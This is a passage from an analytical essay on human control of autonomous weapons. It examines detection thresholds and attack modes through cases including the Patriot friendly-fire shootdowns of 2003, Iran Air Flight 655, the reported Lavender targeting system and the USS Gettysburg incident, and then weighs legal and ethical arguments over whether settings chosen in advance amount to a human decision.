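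Scarce ammunition protects people more evenly, because a crew that wastes an interceptor loses it no matter who was in its path. A crew that expects no resupply for a month has good reason to raise the threshold for firing. This restraint weakens as weapons become cheaper. If a unit has a thousand inexpensive drones and its superiors count hits, it may be willing to waste ten drones to hit one tank.

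Legal advisers can also push for stricter settings, since attackers must take feasible precautions to protect civilians, but they need to know which settings matter. A lawyer may carefully review the approved target types, the area and the attack mode and never learn that a threshold exists, because it is in a configuration file instead of the mission plan. Even if she sees that the threshold is 0.5, she cannot judge it without an estimate of how many false alarms it will cause in that area.

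Operators may also want fewer false alarms to reduce their workload. This motive is weaker in veto mode, where an exhausted operator can clear alarms from the screen by doing nothing.

The balance between pressure for caution and pressure to attack probably depends on where the army uses the weapon. In peacetime air defence, most aircraft are civilian or friendly and a mistaken attack becomes international news, so the pressure for caution is strong. The pressure to attack is likely to be strongest with cheap weapons used in large numbers, far from friendly troops and where investigators cannot reach.

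## What part did settings play in real incidents?

Settings contributed to the loss of a British jet in March 2003, when an American Patriot battery mistook it for a missile, and probably to the loss of an American jet less than two weeks later. In other well-known cases, either people misread accurate data or too little information is public to show which settings were in use.

### Patriot's automatic mode

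Patriot is an American system of radars, computers and launchers that defends against aircraft and missiles. Its semi-automatic mode is a consent mode and its automatic mode is a veto mode. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, was told by one of the manufacturer's engineers that the designers had adapted Safeguard's software. Safeguard was meant to intercept missiles at the edge of space, where no airliners fly, and a single miss could have let a warhead destroy a city. Patriot searches a lower and much more crowded part of the sky, so it is more likely to misclassify something.

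When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step. The results looked good, and the Army kept relying on the automatic mode. Hawley argued against this in an unpublished 1992 paper, without success. He has an interest in seeing the later accidents as proof that he was right, but he says one of the Army's own investigators came to the same view.

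### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the RAF's board of inquiry found.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming directly at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

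The most important setting was the list of criteria the computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. The criteria were based on the many types available worldwide, which made them "very broad", and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The board thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria have much the same effect as a low detection threshold, because more objects qualify as targets. It is unclear from the summary who chose the criteria, but the crew were in effect using a worldwide default that nobody had adjusted for this war.

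The Army could probably have tightened Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles with little loss of protection. Patriot's main task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, which it classified separately, so the change would not have weakened that defence.

A second setting was missing. Coalition aircraft used two kinds of IFF code, one encrypted (Mode 4) and one unencrypted (Mode 1), but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely, though it may not have made much difference. The board's best explanation for why the Tornado did not answer IFF queries was a power failure that the cockpit did not display, and a transponder without power might not have answered in either mode.

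The board also criticised the crew's training. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The board lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributory factors, but "autonomous" here means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach the battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The summary does not specify whether the battery was in automatic mode. The mode may not have mattered much, because a crew who believed that a missile was a minute away would probably have approved the attack in consent mode too.

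The American and British governments emphasised different causes. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American officials attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, also named the transponder in a statement to Parliament, along with the "wide classification criteria" and the weak rules of engagement. These explanations are compatible, because the transponder failure kept the Tornado from identifying itself, and the broad criteria meant that an aircraft that did not identify itself could be classified as a missile.

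### The American F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before it fired again. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but had them switch their launchers to standby. The system could then classify targets and plan attacks, but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This was an improvised consent mode, with the order to return a launcher to ready serving as approval to fire.

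On 2 April, the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley thinks the officer only wanted to prepare and had forgotten, or never knew, that the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed while returning to his aircraft carrier.

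Official findings differ from Hawley's account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) says that operators at two batteries and a command centre all took the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes a summary of the investigation, according to which the command centre's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile". In this version the staff meant to fire and were wrong only about the target, whereas in Hawley's nobody at the command post had decided to fire yet, and the combination of settings turned a routine order into an attack.

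Hawley's account is more detailed and explains how experienced people could have made the mistake, but he published it 14 years later, in what he calls a mostly personal story. If he is right, this is the clearest known case of a person losing a decision because of a setting. Neither setting was unreasonable by itself, but using one to compensate for the other was dangerous because everyone who gave or received an order then had to remember both.

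The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director because, in its view, there was enough evidence to stop the missile after its launch. Hawley considers this hindsight. Stopping the missile was also a lot to expect of someone who, by Hawley's account, had not intended to launch it.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then forbade them to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This was a very strict consent mode, and Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval. The restriction did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot defended. Similar restrictions still applied when he wrote in 2017.

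### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, examined Patriot's performance in the whole war. Its full report is secret, but in the public summary the board called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and described operators as trained to trust the software. That design would suit heavy missile attacks, but in the 30 days of the war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

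The Patriot incidents show the base-rate problem from the worked example, but with real casualties. The board estimated that Patriot's 60 or so fire units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made two million such observations, the two mistaken attacks amount to a very low error rate of one in a million. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements in the war, so 18% of their engagements were against their own side.

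The automatic protocol also had benefits. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the interceptions clearly worked, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Commanders also feared chemical warheads, so a permissive setting for ballistic missiles was easy to justify. The board asked for a protocol with more operator oversight and control, and for the changes to software, displays and training that this would require, but it did not ask the Army to abandon automation.

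Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing recommended that crews operate Patriot manually rather than on automatic. The briefing also acknowledged that the system had identified aircraft unreliably in earlier exercises.

The operators may not have known this. Hawley found that operational tests had revealed misclassified tracks, but the information never reached training or operating procedures. The crews practised fixed routines and had little reason to doubt what the screen showed. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, because designers, trainers and commanders had made the relevant decisions years earlier.

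In his later paper, Hawley observes that American policy had long required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined it, and in practice it could mean little more than having somebody at the console. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whichever mode it is in. He still thinks a highly automated mode is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who tried to approve everything would be overwhelmed.

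### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used.

The ship's Aegis system tracked the airliner correctly. The airliner was climbing on a normal commercial route and sending a civilian transponder code. But the crew identified it as an F-14 fighter, and some reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain had only a few minutes to decide. The crew sent radio warnings, got no reply, and fired two missiles on his order.

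The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with the ship's recorded data. It found that the system had worked as designed and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew understood what they saw. But the large screens did not show altitude, so someone had to compare successive figures on a smaller display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

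No setting is known to have decided the attack on Flight 655. A person identified the target, a person approved the attack, and the approval was not a formality. The attack would pass a simple test of human control, even though the decision was terrible and rested on claims that the ship's own data contradicted.

Aegis had the airliner's altitude right, but whether it would have attacked in an automatic mode depends on the rules the crew had entered. A rule to attack unidentified aircraft approaching from Iran might have led to the same result, so the incident does not show that the crew should have let the computer decide. Bode and Watts, who include Flight 655 among their cases, argue that automation leaves operators of air defence systems with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". The Vincennes crew's role was complex, but it was more than minimal.

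### Lavender

People also made the final decisions in the best-known case from Gaza. Lavender, which reportedly marks people as suspected militants, is a targeting decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. *Lavender*, Abraham's (2024) investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, made the system widely known. The investigation relies on unnamed intelligence officers, and Fortune (2024), which summarised it, could not verify their claims.

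According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list included as many as 37,000 names. The officers said the number of suspected militants depended on where the army set the threshold, which it reportedly lowered when commanders pressed for more targets. If this is accurate, lowering the threshold closely resembles the effect of a target quota in the worked example.

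Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reports that the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists early in the war and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence. One officer said that he and his colleagues often acted as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male. This check catches a mistake only if the machine has marked a woman. It cannot distinguish a militant from a male civil defence worker, and Fortune reports that the dataset included some civil defence workers.

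The officers said that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. They probably meant that 10% of the people it marked were not militants, which would be about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000. They cannot have meant that it marked 10% of all civilians, because Gaza has more than two million inhabitants and the list would then have contained some 200,000 wrong names. The figure excludes relatives and neighbours who died in the attacks. It also depends on what counts as an error, since some of those marked reportedly had a loose connection to a militant group.

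The error rate would also rise if the army lowered the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the names on a list of 27,000 are wrong, and that lowering the threshold adds another 10,000 names, half of them wrong. About 21% of the whole list would then be wrong. An officer who still believed the 10% figure would assume about half the real error rate, and a 20-second check would not correct this.

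Time pressure does not fully explain such short checks. Checking 37,000 people for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, which 30 analysts working eight hours a day could complete in less than four weeks. When an attack can happen may depend on where the target is, but analysts can usually check who the target is in advance, unlike a warship's crew facing a missile. If the reports about Lavender are right, the army chose to have its officers spend so little time on each check.

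The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejected this account. It told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and not a list of confirmed militants whom soldiers could attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In a further explanation, the IDF called claims that its tools select targets autonomously "completely false".

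Parts of both accounts could be true. The army mostly described its rules, while the officers described what they did. An independent examination required by a directive may last 20 seconds in practice. An army could also call a system a database even if it ranks people. But if Lavender produced no scores, it had no threshold to adjust, so whether the setting existed is in dispute. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

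Later reporting has not resolved this. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* repeats the 10% figure and adds the views of lawyers. One of them, the UN special rapporteur Ben Saul, said that over-reliance on such systems gives the devastation in Gaza a veneer of rationality. The magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes an intelligence database listing 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The army confirmed that the database exists.

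The share of civilians among the dead does not show how accurately Lavender identified militants, because many civilians could have died beside a correctly identified militant or in attacks that had nothing to do with the system. A better test would be to check each name Lavender marked against the later database. According to the reporters' sources, the database came from the armed groups' own internal documents, so it might be a fairly independent check, although the reporters could not verify the documents. Investigators would also need to know which threshold was in use when Lavender marked each name.

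### USS Gettysburg

The most recent case with published findings involves another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg. In the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, the ship fired at two returning American jets and hit one. The new watch did not know that the ship's IFF was faulty. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile like those Houthi forces in Yemen were firing at the American ships.

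IFF was one of several sources of evidence that had failed or weakened. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, went down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times. A radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar. The Gettysburg had also reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the attacks. People on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed on the carrier.

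The reduced radar coverage was a setting, and the crew had a good reason for it. It may have left them less time to follow the jets before classifying them, but the published findings give no indication of how much difference this made. The IFF fault had a similar effect to a change in settings, although it was not a setting itself. It made friendly jets appear as "unknown" too, so that label became much weaker evidence.

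The investigators still found that sailors across the carrier's group had enough information and time to prevent the attack, as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also blamed people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

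No one made effective use of the power to stop firing, either. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain, who could have ordered a ceasefire, did not do so until almost five minutes after the first report of an attack. The Gettysburg fired the second missile within about a minute of the first, so even a fairly quick order might have come too late to stop it. The ship also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

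U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, lists only human causes: too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a superior seems to be making a mistake. The training problem is plausible, since the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. But the summary leaves out the equipment. Officials told The War Zone and other reporters that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident to correct deficiencies in Aegis.

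Neither the summary nor the press accounts name the Aegis mode or the doctrine statements in force that night, and the Navy heavily redacted the report. The finding that the captain decided to fire suggests that a person approved the attack, as is normal on Aegis ships. It is unclear whether a doctrine statement helped to label an unknown aircraft as a missile on the crew's screens or the crew reached that conclusion themselves.

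### Comparing the cases

One way to compare these incidents is to ask whether each attack would still have happened with a different setting and everything else the same.

| Case | Setting | Who chose it | Would a stricter setting have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Broad criteria for recognising missiles | Not public | Probably |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic mode with launchers on standby | Commanders, after the Tornado | Yes on Hawley's account, unclear on the official one |
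| Flight 655, 1988 | None known to have been decisive | – | Probably not |
| Lavender | Score needed to become a target, and length of the check | Army officers, according to unnamed sources | Probably, if the sources are right |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Reduced radar coverage; Aegis rules not public | The crew, for the radar | Unclear |

The attack mode was decisive in at most one of these cases, the F/A-18, so it explains less than the public debate about it might suggest. The crew that shot down the Tornado probably believed the symbol on their screen so firmly that a request for approval would have changed nothing. The captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg both wrongly approved firing. The outcomes seem to have depended at least as much on what counted as a missile, how little evidence that classification required, and whether the crew knew that some of the evidence was missing.

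These cases are not a representative sample. Three of the five attacks hit the attacker's own side, which gave the armed forces a strong reason to investigate, and no government could ignore the loss of an airliner like Flight 655. Mistaken attacks on civilians in enemy territory may get no inquiry, so settings could matter much more often than the published cases suggest.

Outsiders may learn little from even a thorough inquiry if the armed forces withhold the settings. The Navy may have good reasons to keep the Gettysburg's doctrine statements secret, since an enemy who knew them could design an attack around them. But it could say whether the statements contributed to the misidentification without publishing them, much as the British board criticised Patriot's criteria without listing them.

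## Does choosing settings in advance count as controlling the attack?

Choosing settings in advance counts as controlling an attack if the person who chose them could foresee well enough what the weapon would attack. People disagree about how much that person must foresee. Some think a commander needs to know only the kind of target, the area and the time, while others think somebody has to judge the particular object shortly before the attack. The question also affects how these weapons are defined. The UN expert group's 2026 wording, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, covers weapons that engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", and it is unclear whether setting target parameters is an intervention.

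### The argument that a setting is a decision

Armies have long used weapons that act after someone launches them. An artillery officer who shells a headquarters decides on the attack without choosing which room the shell hits. A commander who sends a loitering munition to attack air defence radars in one valley between two and three o'clock seems to make a similar decision. She chooses the type of target, the place and the time, and leaves only the task of finding the radars to the weapon. If she also sets the detection threshold, she chooses how much doubt to accept.

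The United States took this position in its 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks. Its examples include the HARM missile and the SMArt 155 artillery shell, which sense categories of target and guide themselves to them. According to the paper, people who fire such weapons do not delegate a decision to a machine, because the programming carries out what they intended. The commander judges beforehand whether the targets are lawful, so the weapon does not have to. The commander can also limit the weapon to a military area or to a signature that civilian objects generally lack, such as the emissions of a military radar.

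The paper also separates human judgement over the use of force from human control over the weapon. An operator might control every function of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgement if she only presses a button by reflex to approve its recommendations. Roff and Moyes start from much the same premise, but they want more human control, while the United States thinks the term "human control" obscures the real problems. It also thinks automation can improve judgement by relieving the operator of routine tasks.

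The paper supports this with a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft when it is about to hit the ground and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot briefly loses control but gets what he wants. This is a good example of automation serving a person's intentions, but an unusually easy one, because pilots almost never want to hit the ground and the designers could know that years in advance. But whether a commander wants to attack a particular vehicle depends on facts about that vehicle.

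A further argument is that people may decide better in advance. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, points out that training can speed up rules of thumb but not slow, reflective reasoning. She therefore proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents patients use to specify what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. A commander would work with lawyers, engineers and other experts to set out which missions a system may carry out, which risks the commander accepts and who is responsible for what. They would rehearse in simulations that slow down systems too fast for people to follow and speed up those that do little for weeks, such as a surveillance submarine.

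Comparing such a directive with an ideal operator who sees everything and has time to think would be unfair. The operator in the air defence battery had ten seconds to decide and saw only a symbol on a screen. A commander who spent a week choosing the settings may well have exercised more judgement over the attack than she did.

Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* uses the example of a strike that kills six noncombatants to argue that asking only whether the operator had control overlooks the designers, and the campaign planner who authorised the weapon to strike in remote areas. This is a good reason to count earlier choices as part of human control, but they could be necessary without being enough.

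### The argument that it is not

The opposing argument is that a setting describes a class of objects, whereas the law requires a judgement about each individual object. Its best-known defender is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL. ICRC (2026) holds that distinction, proportionality and precautions presuppose human judgement of the specific context, which people cannot delegate to a machine process. The weapon compares objects with a generalised "target profile", a term from ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, so its user does not choose or even know the specific target. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023) concludes that sensor processing determines what the weapon attacks, when and where.

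This argument is strong for the radars in the valley. If only military radars emit a certain signal, a weapon that homes in on it can satisfy the rule of distinction without anyone looking at the individual radar. But the signal doesn't indicate what is beside the radar. Israel's Harpy NG, a loitering munition, can search for radars for up to nine hours. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry that an enemy could move a mobile radar next to a school in that time. The radar would still emit the right signal, but attacking it might be disproportionate.

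Circumstances also change after activation, as the American example of a ceasefire shows. A time limit protects people only if it is short compared with how fast the situation changes. Suppose a commander checks that a street is empty, and civilians enter it at random, on average once every 30 minutes. The chance that nobody has entered after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/30), which is about 97% after one minute and 14% after an hour. Her decision may have been excellent when she made it, but an hour later it rests on a fact that is probably no longer true. ICRC (2019) states more generally that the user's uncertainty grows as the environment or task becomes more complex and as the weapon has more freedom in time and space.

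The American argument depends on personnel setting the parameters for when, where and how a weapon uses force, but sometimes nobody chooses one of those parameters for the attack in question. If a commander chose the area and the hours but never learned that the weapon had a detection threshold, she did not decide how much doubt to accept. The engineer who picked the factory value did not decide that for this attack either. Such a value may also fail the tracing condition, which requires at least one person behind the outcome who understood what the system could do.

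The 2018 paper is not entirely consistent about this. It concludes from studies of the Patriot shootdowns that failures can often result from operator error, and recommends better training and adherence to procedures. But if settings are decisions, then whoever gave Patriot its very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles also helped decide to fire at the Tornado. A state that wants to count settings as human control should be ready to investigate the people who chose them as closely as it investigates the crew.

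Devitt cites some of the best evidence against her own proposal. Patients have written advance care directives since the 1970s, but extensive evidence shows that these often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illness rarely develops as anyone imagined. She thinks war is likely to be at least as confusing. She replies that designers can limit a machine to a few functions whose behaviour a commander can foresee. She also argues that a commander who receives only part of the facts has not really decided, just as a patient who signs without the relevant information has not really consented.

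### A ship and a town

A warship under missile attack is the best case for advance settings. Suppose the captain sets the ship's gun to fire at anything within a few miles that is on course to hit the ship and moving faster than a chosen speed. These settings describe a class of objects, but almost everything in that class is a missile, and civilians are rarely near a missile over open sea. The captain can know this the day before. An operator who had to approve each shot would have about five seconds to decide and would learn little in that time beyond what the radar had already measured.

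Even here, choosing a setting does not give the captain control indefinitely. If friendly jets return at four o'clock, a gun left on a setting that was sensible at noon can kill a pilot. The captain controls the attack only if someone on board keeps checking whether her reasons still apply and can switch the gun to consent mode when they do not. The crew can do this because they travel with the weapon, unlike the operator of a drone that has lost its link.

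Searching for people in a town is much harder. Suppose a commander sends drones to attack men with rifles in four streets for two hours. Some of these men may be police officers or shopkeepers guarding their stock. A fighter may drop his rifle and surrender, or lie wounded beside it. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, so a man who is a lawful target when the attack begins may stop being one before the two hours are over.

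Brehm (2019) writes in *Targeting people* that attackers in such a situation must do everything feasible to verify the target, and be able to suspend or cancel an attack that would cause disproportionate harm. Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must also treat him as one. The detection threshold in effect turns this rule into a number that sets how much doubt stops an attack. But the number is the same for a man alone on a roof and a man in a bread queue, although a careful soldier would want to know much more before shooting the man in the queue.

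A supporter of advance settings could improve the order so that the drones attack only people who are firing at friendly troops, and only if the camera shows nobody else within 20 metres. This would prevent many wrong attacks, and it would probably be better than a tired operator who approves every proposal. But the order still leaves out military advantage, which the proportionality rule also requires the commander to weigh. Killing a machine-gunner who blocks a bridge may justify a serious risk to others, but an hour later, when the troops have crossed elsewhere, it may justify none. To include this in the settings, the commander would have to predict the course of the battle.

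The American paper's reasoning gives little support to the town order. Its examples of autonomous functions involve projectiles, radars, vehicles and military areas. Its argument from signatures works only if civilians generally lack the signature, but many civilians carry rifles, and more carry something that looks like one.

Deciding in advance is an improvement only if lack of time is a bigger problem than lack of information. For the ship, most of the necessary information is available beforehand, when people have time to think. For the town, much of it appears only in the last minutes, so the commander who decides calmly in advance knows too little, and the operator on the spot may not have enough time to use the new information.

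### High control by default

Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's default rule, a person chooses each target. States could depart from this rule only by agreeing internationally on exceptions written as if-then rules. The "if" part would describe what the weapon is for, what it attacks, where it operates and how it works. The "then" part would set the person's role, such as holding a veto over a system that only defends against incoming objects.

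Their rule also sets a default for states. If nobody has negotiated about a new weapon, the strict requirement applies, and a government that wants less control has to make its case to the others. They defend this default as a precaution, because commanders can't reliably predict what a complex weapon will do in a cluttered place. A weapon that loiters, learns or acts in a swarm would normally need more control.

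They hold that advance limits on area and time are generally not enough for a person to control the attack, unless the limits are so tight that the targeting decision can be reliably traced to a person. A commander may fire several missiles at a particular line of tanks without specifying which missile hits which tank. She has decided to destroy those tanks, so how the targets are divided among the missiles hardly matters. The British Brimstone missile can also search for targets inside a box that the operator has drawn. They think the weapon makes the targeting decision in that case, but they call it borderline because an operator would not fire a missile into a box she believed to be empty.

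Critics object that this default is impractical at machine speed. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue that direct human control gives up the speed that makes autonomous systems useful, and that the enemy can jam a constant radio link. The exceptions might also come too late. The United States argued in 2018 that technology would make international standards obsolete soon after states set them.

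The objection about speed is weaker than it seems for missile defence, which Amoroso and Tamburrini would exempt anyway. It is stronger for attacks on an enemy who jams radio links or uses fast autonomous weapons. A side that waits for human approval could lose drones, ground and soldiers. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* accepts some of this risk and suggests that autonomous systems may have to run at human speed, because earlier human input cannot replace control during use.

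The Brimstone's history shows that high control can be practical in wartime. Its first version worked only autonomously, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow. In 2007 the Royal Air Force therefore asked for a modification that let people select targets with a laser. But the insurgents there had little ability to jam or outpace British aircraft, so the same solution might not work against a large modern army.

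### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They credit Devitt with the term but use it differently. Devitt's commander writes a detailed directive in advance, whereas their commander gives the machine a purpose, some limits and a desired result, and leaves it to carry out the task. They base this on mission command, a long-established way of leading soldiers in which subordinates use their own initiative to carry out the commander's intent.

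They illustrate the idea with an invented evacuation. A commander sends an autonomous vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to a field hospital. He tells it to stay concealed, and to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of it partway through and approves.

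Hepworth and colleagues see this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is, because waiting for an answer could have killed the soldier. But it is a worrying model for attacks, because the 5% limit stopped applying as soon as the link failed. If a weapon had permission to attack within five kilometres and found a target at 5.4, approval afterwards would not help anyone it had killed by mistake. The Pentagon requires weapons that run out of time to stop or ask for input, and that rule would suit this situation better.

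However, a weapon that never exceeds its limits has much less initiative than a lieutenant under mission command. The lieutenant may also notice that an order no longer serves its purpose, and can be held responsible for departing from it. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust between commander and subordinate does not carry over to machines. For attacks, meaningful human command therefore seems to mean either strict limits, which are mostly advance settings under another name, or flexible ones, which let the machine decide when the commander's limits apply.

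### How finely the person specifies the goal

A person who "sets parameters" may decide a great deal or very little. In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) propose a measure called goal-specification granularity, which is how much a person has fixed when configuring and launching a system. They developed it for civilians who launch AI cyberattacks, so the weapons in the last column are only analogies.

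| Level | What the person fixes | A comparable order to a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and every step | Hit this bridge at noon, by this route |
| 2 | Target and kind of method | Hit this bridge with a missile, by any route |
| 3 | Target | Destroy this bridge by any available means |
| 4 | A class or area of targets | Destroy any air defence radar in this valley |
| 5 | An objective | Weaken the enemy's air defences |

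Their legal question is whether the person who launches the attack directly causes the harm. They see little difficulty at the first two levels and growing uncertainty at the next two. At level 5 the existing test no longer works, because the system makes the decisions that matter after the person has left. They see a mine differently because the rule that sets it off is fixed when someone lays it, even though the victim is unknown, so they treat the explosion as carrying out a human decision.

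The scale is useful because it is independent of the attack mode. Someone can give a level 5 order and then approve every step, or give a level 1 order and never check on the weapon again. Someone reading a report that a weapon was "in the loop" could not tell which level of order it had been given.

The soldier who laid the mine may be fully responsible for the death of a child who steps on it, but he never judged whether to kill that child. The scale cannot measure whether anyone made that judgment. Specifying an attack in detail helps to establish who decided on it, but does much less to establish whether that person knew enough to decide well.

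The scale also leaves out the detection threshold. Two commanders can both order attacks on "any air defence radar in this valley", and both orders are at level 4, even if one weapon has a strict threshold and the other has one so permissive that it also attacks weather stations. If the weapon recognises radars with software trained on examples, its rule may be as fixed as the mine's but impossible for anyone to state. A weapon that continues to learn after activation has no fixed rule, which is one reason the ICRC thinks such weapons may be indiscriminate by nature.

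### When each side would accept a setting as a decision

Supporters of advance control should reject some settings too. In the American paper, the commander has to make the legal judgements herself and use the weapon in line with its testing and her operators' training. She cannot do this if the weapon uses an inherited threshold that nobody on duty knows about. Keeping a default is a decision only if she knows roughly which objects it will treat as targets in this place, could have changed it, and had a reason not to. If these conditions hold, supporters would accept a setting that describes only a class of targets, provided the class contains few civilian objects and the weapon stops when its time limit expires.

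Opponents could accept a setting if it left the weapon very little to decide. ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* calls for a sufficiently direct and close connection between the user's intent and the consequences in a specific attack. A salvo at a line of tanks that the commander is watching could meet this standard, as might a search lasting only minutes in a small, empty area. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* divides control into awareness, weaponeering (roughly, matching the weapon to the target), control of the context, predictability and accountability. A commander could in principle secure all five before launch, but predictability and control of the context become harder the longer the attack lasts and the more civilians are nearby.

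*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) includes a scoring system that shows how such conditions could trade off. It gives weights of 0.25 each to understanding the system and predicting its actions, 0.30 to the power to override it, and 0.10 each to having time to intervene and being able to audit the decisions afterwards. A weapon that people control only through advance settings could score at most 0.60, because it would lose the points for override and time to intervene. The weights are illustrative, but the required score sensibly rises with the probability that a target is civilian, so 0.60 might be enough at sea and too little in a town. Full marks for prediction require that the user can list the targets in advance. Taken strictly, this would count against defending a ship from missiles, one of the least controversial uses of autonomous weapons, because the captain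 cannot list missiles that the enemy has not yet fired.

The two sides would probably still disagree about the munition in the valley if a road to a village ran past the radars. Suppose the commander has studied the traffic, chosen the quietest hour and set a strict threshold. Supporters would say she has decided on the attack and accepted a small, known risk to people on the road. Opponents would reply that she has estimated the harm from attacks of this kind, and that somebody still has to look at the road before this particular attack.

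## Which safeguards keep the decision with a person, and how can they be tested?

Safeguards keep a decision with a person by narrowing what the weapon can do after activation, or by giving someone the time and information to stop it. The most direct test is to count how many wrong attacks operators stop, and how many right ones they let through, at the settings they would use in combat.

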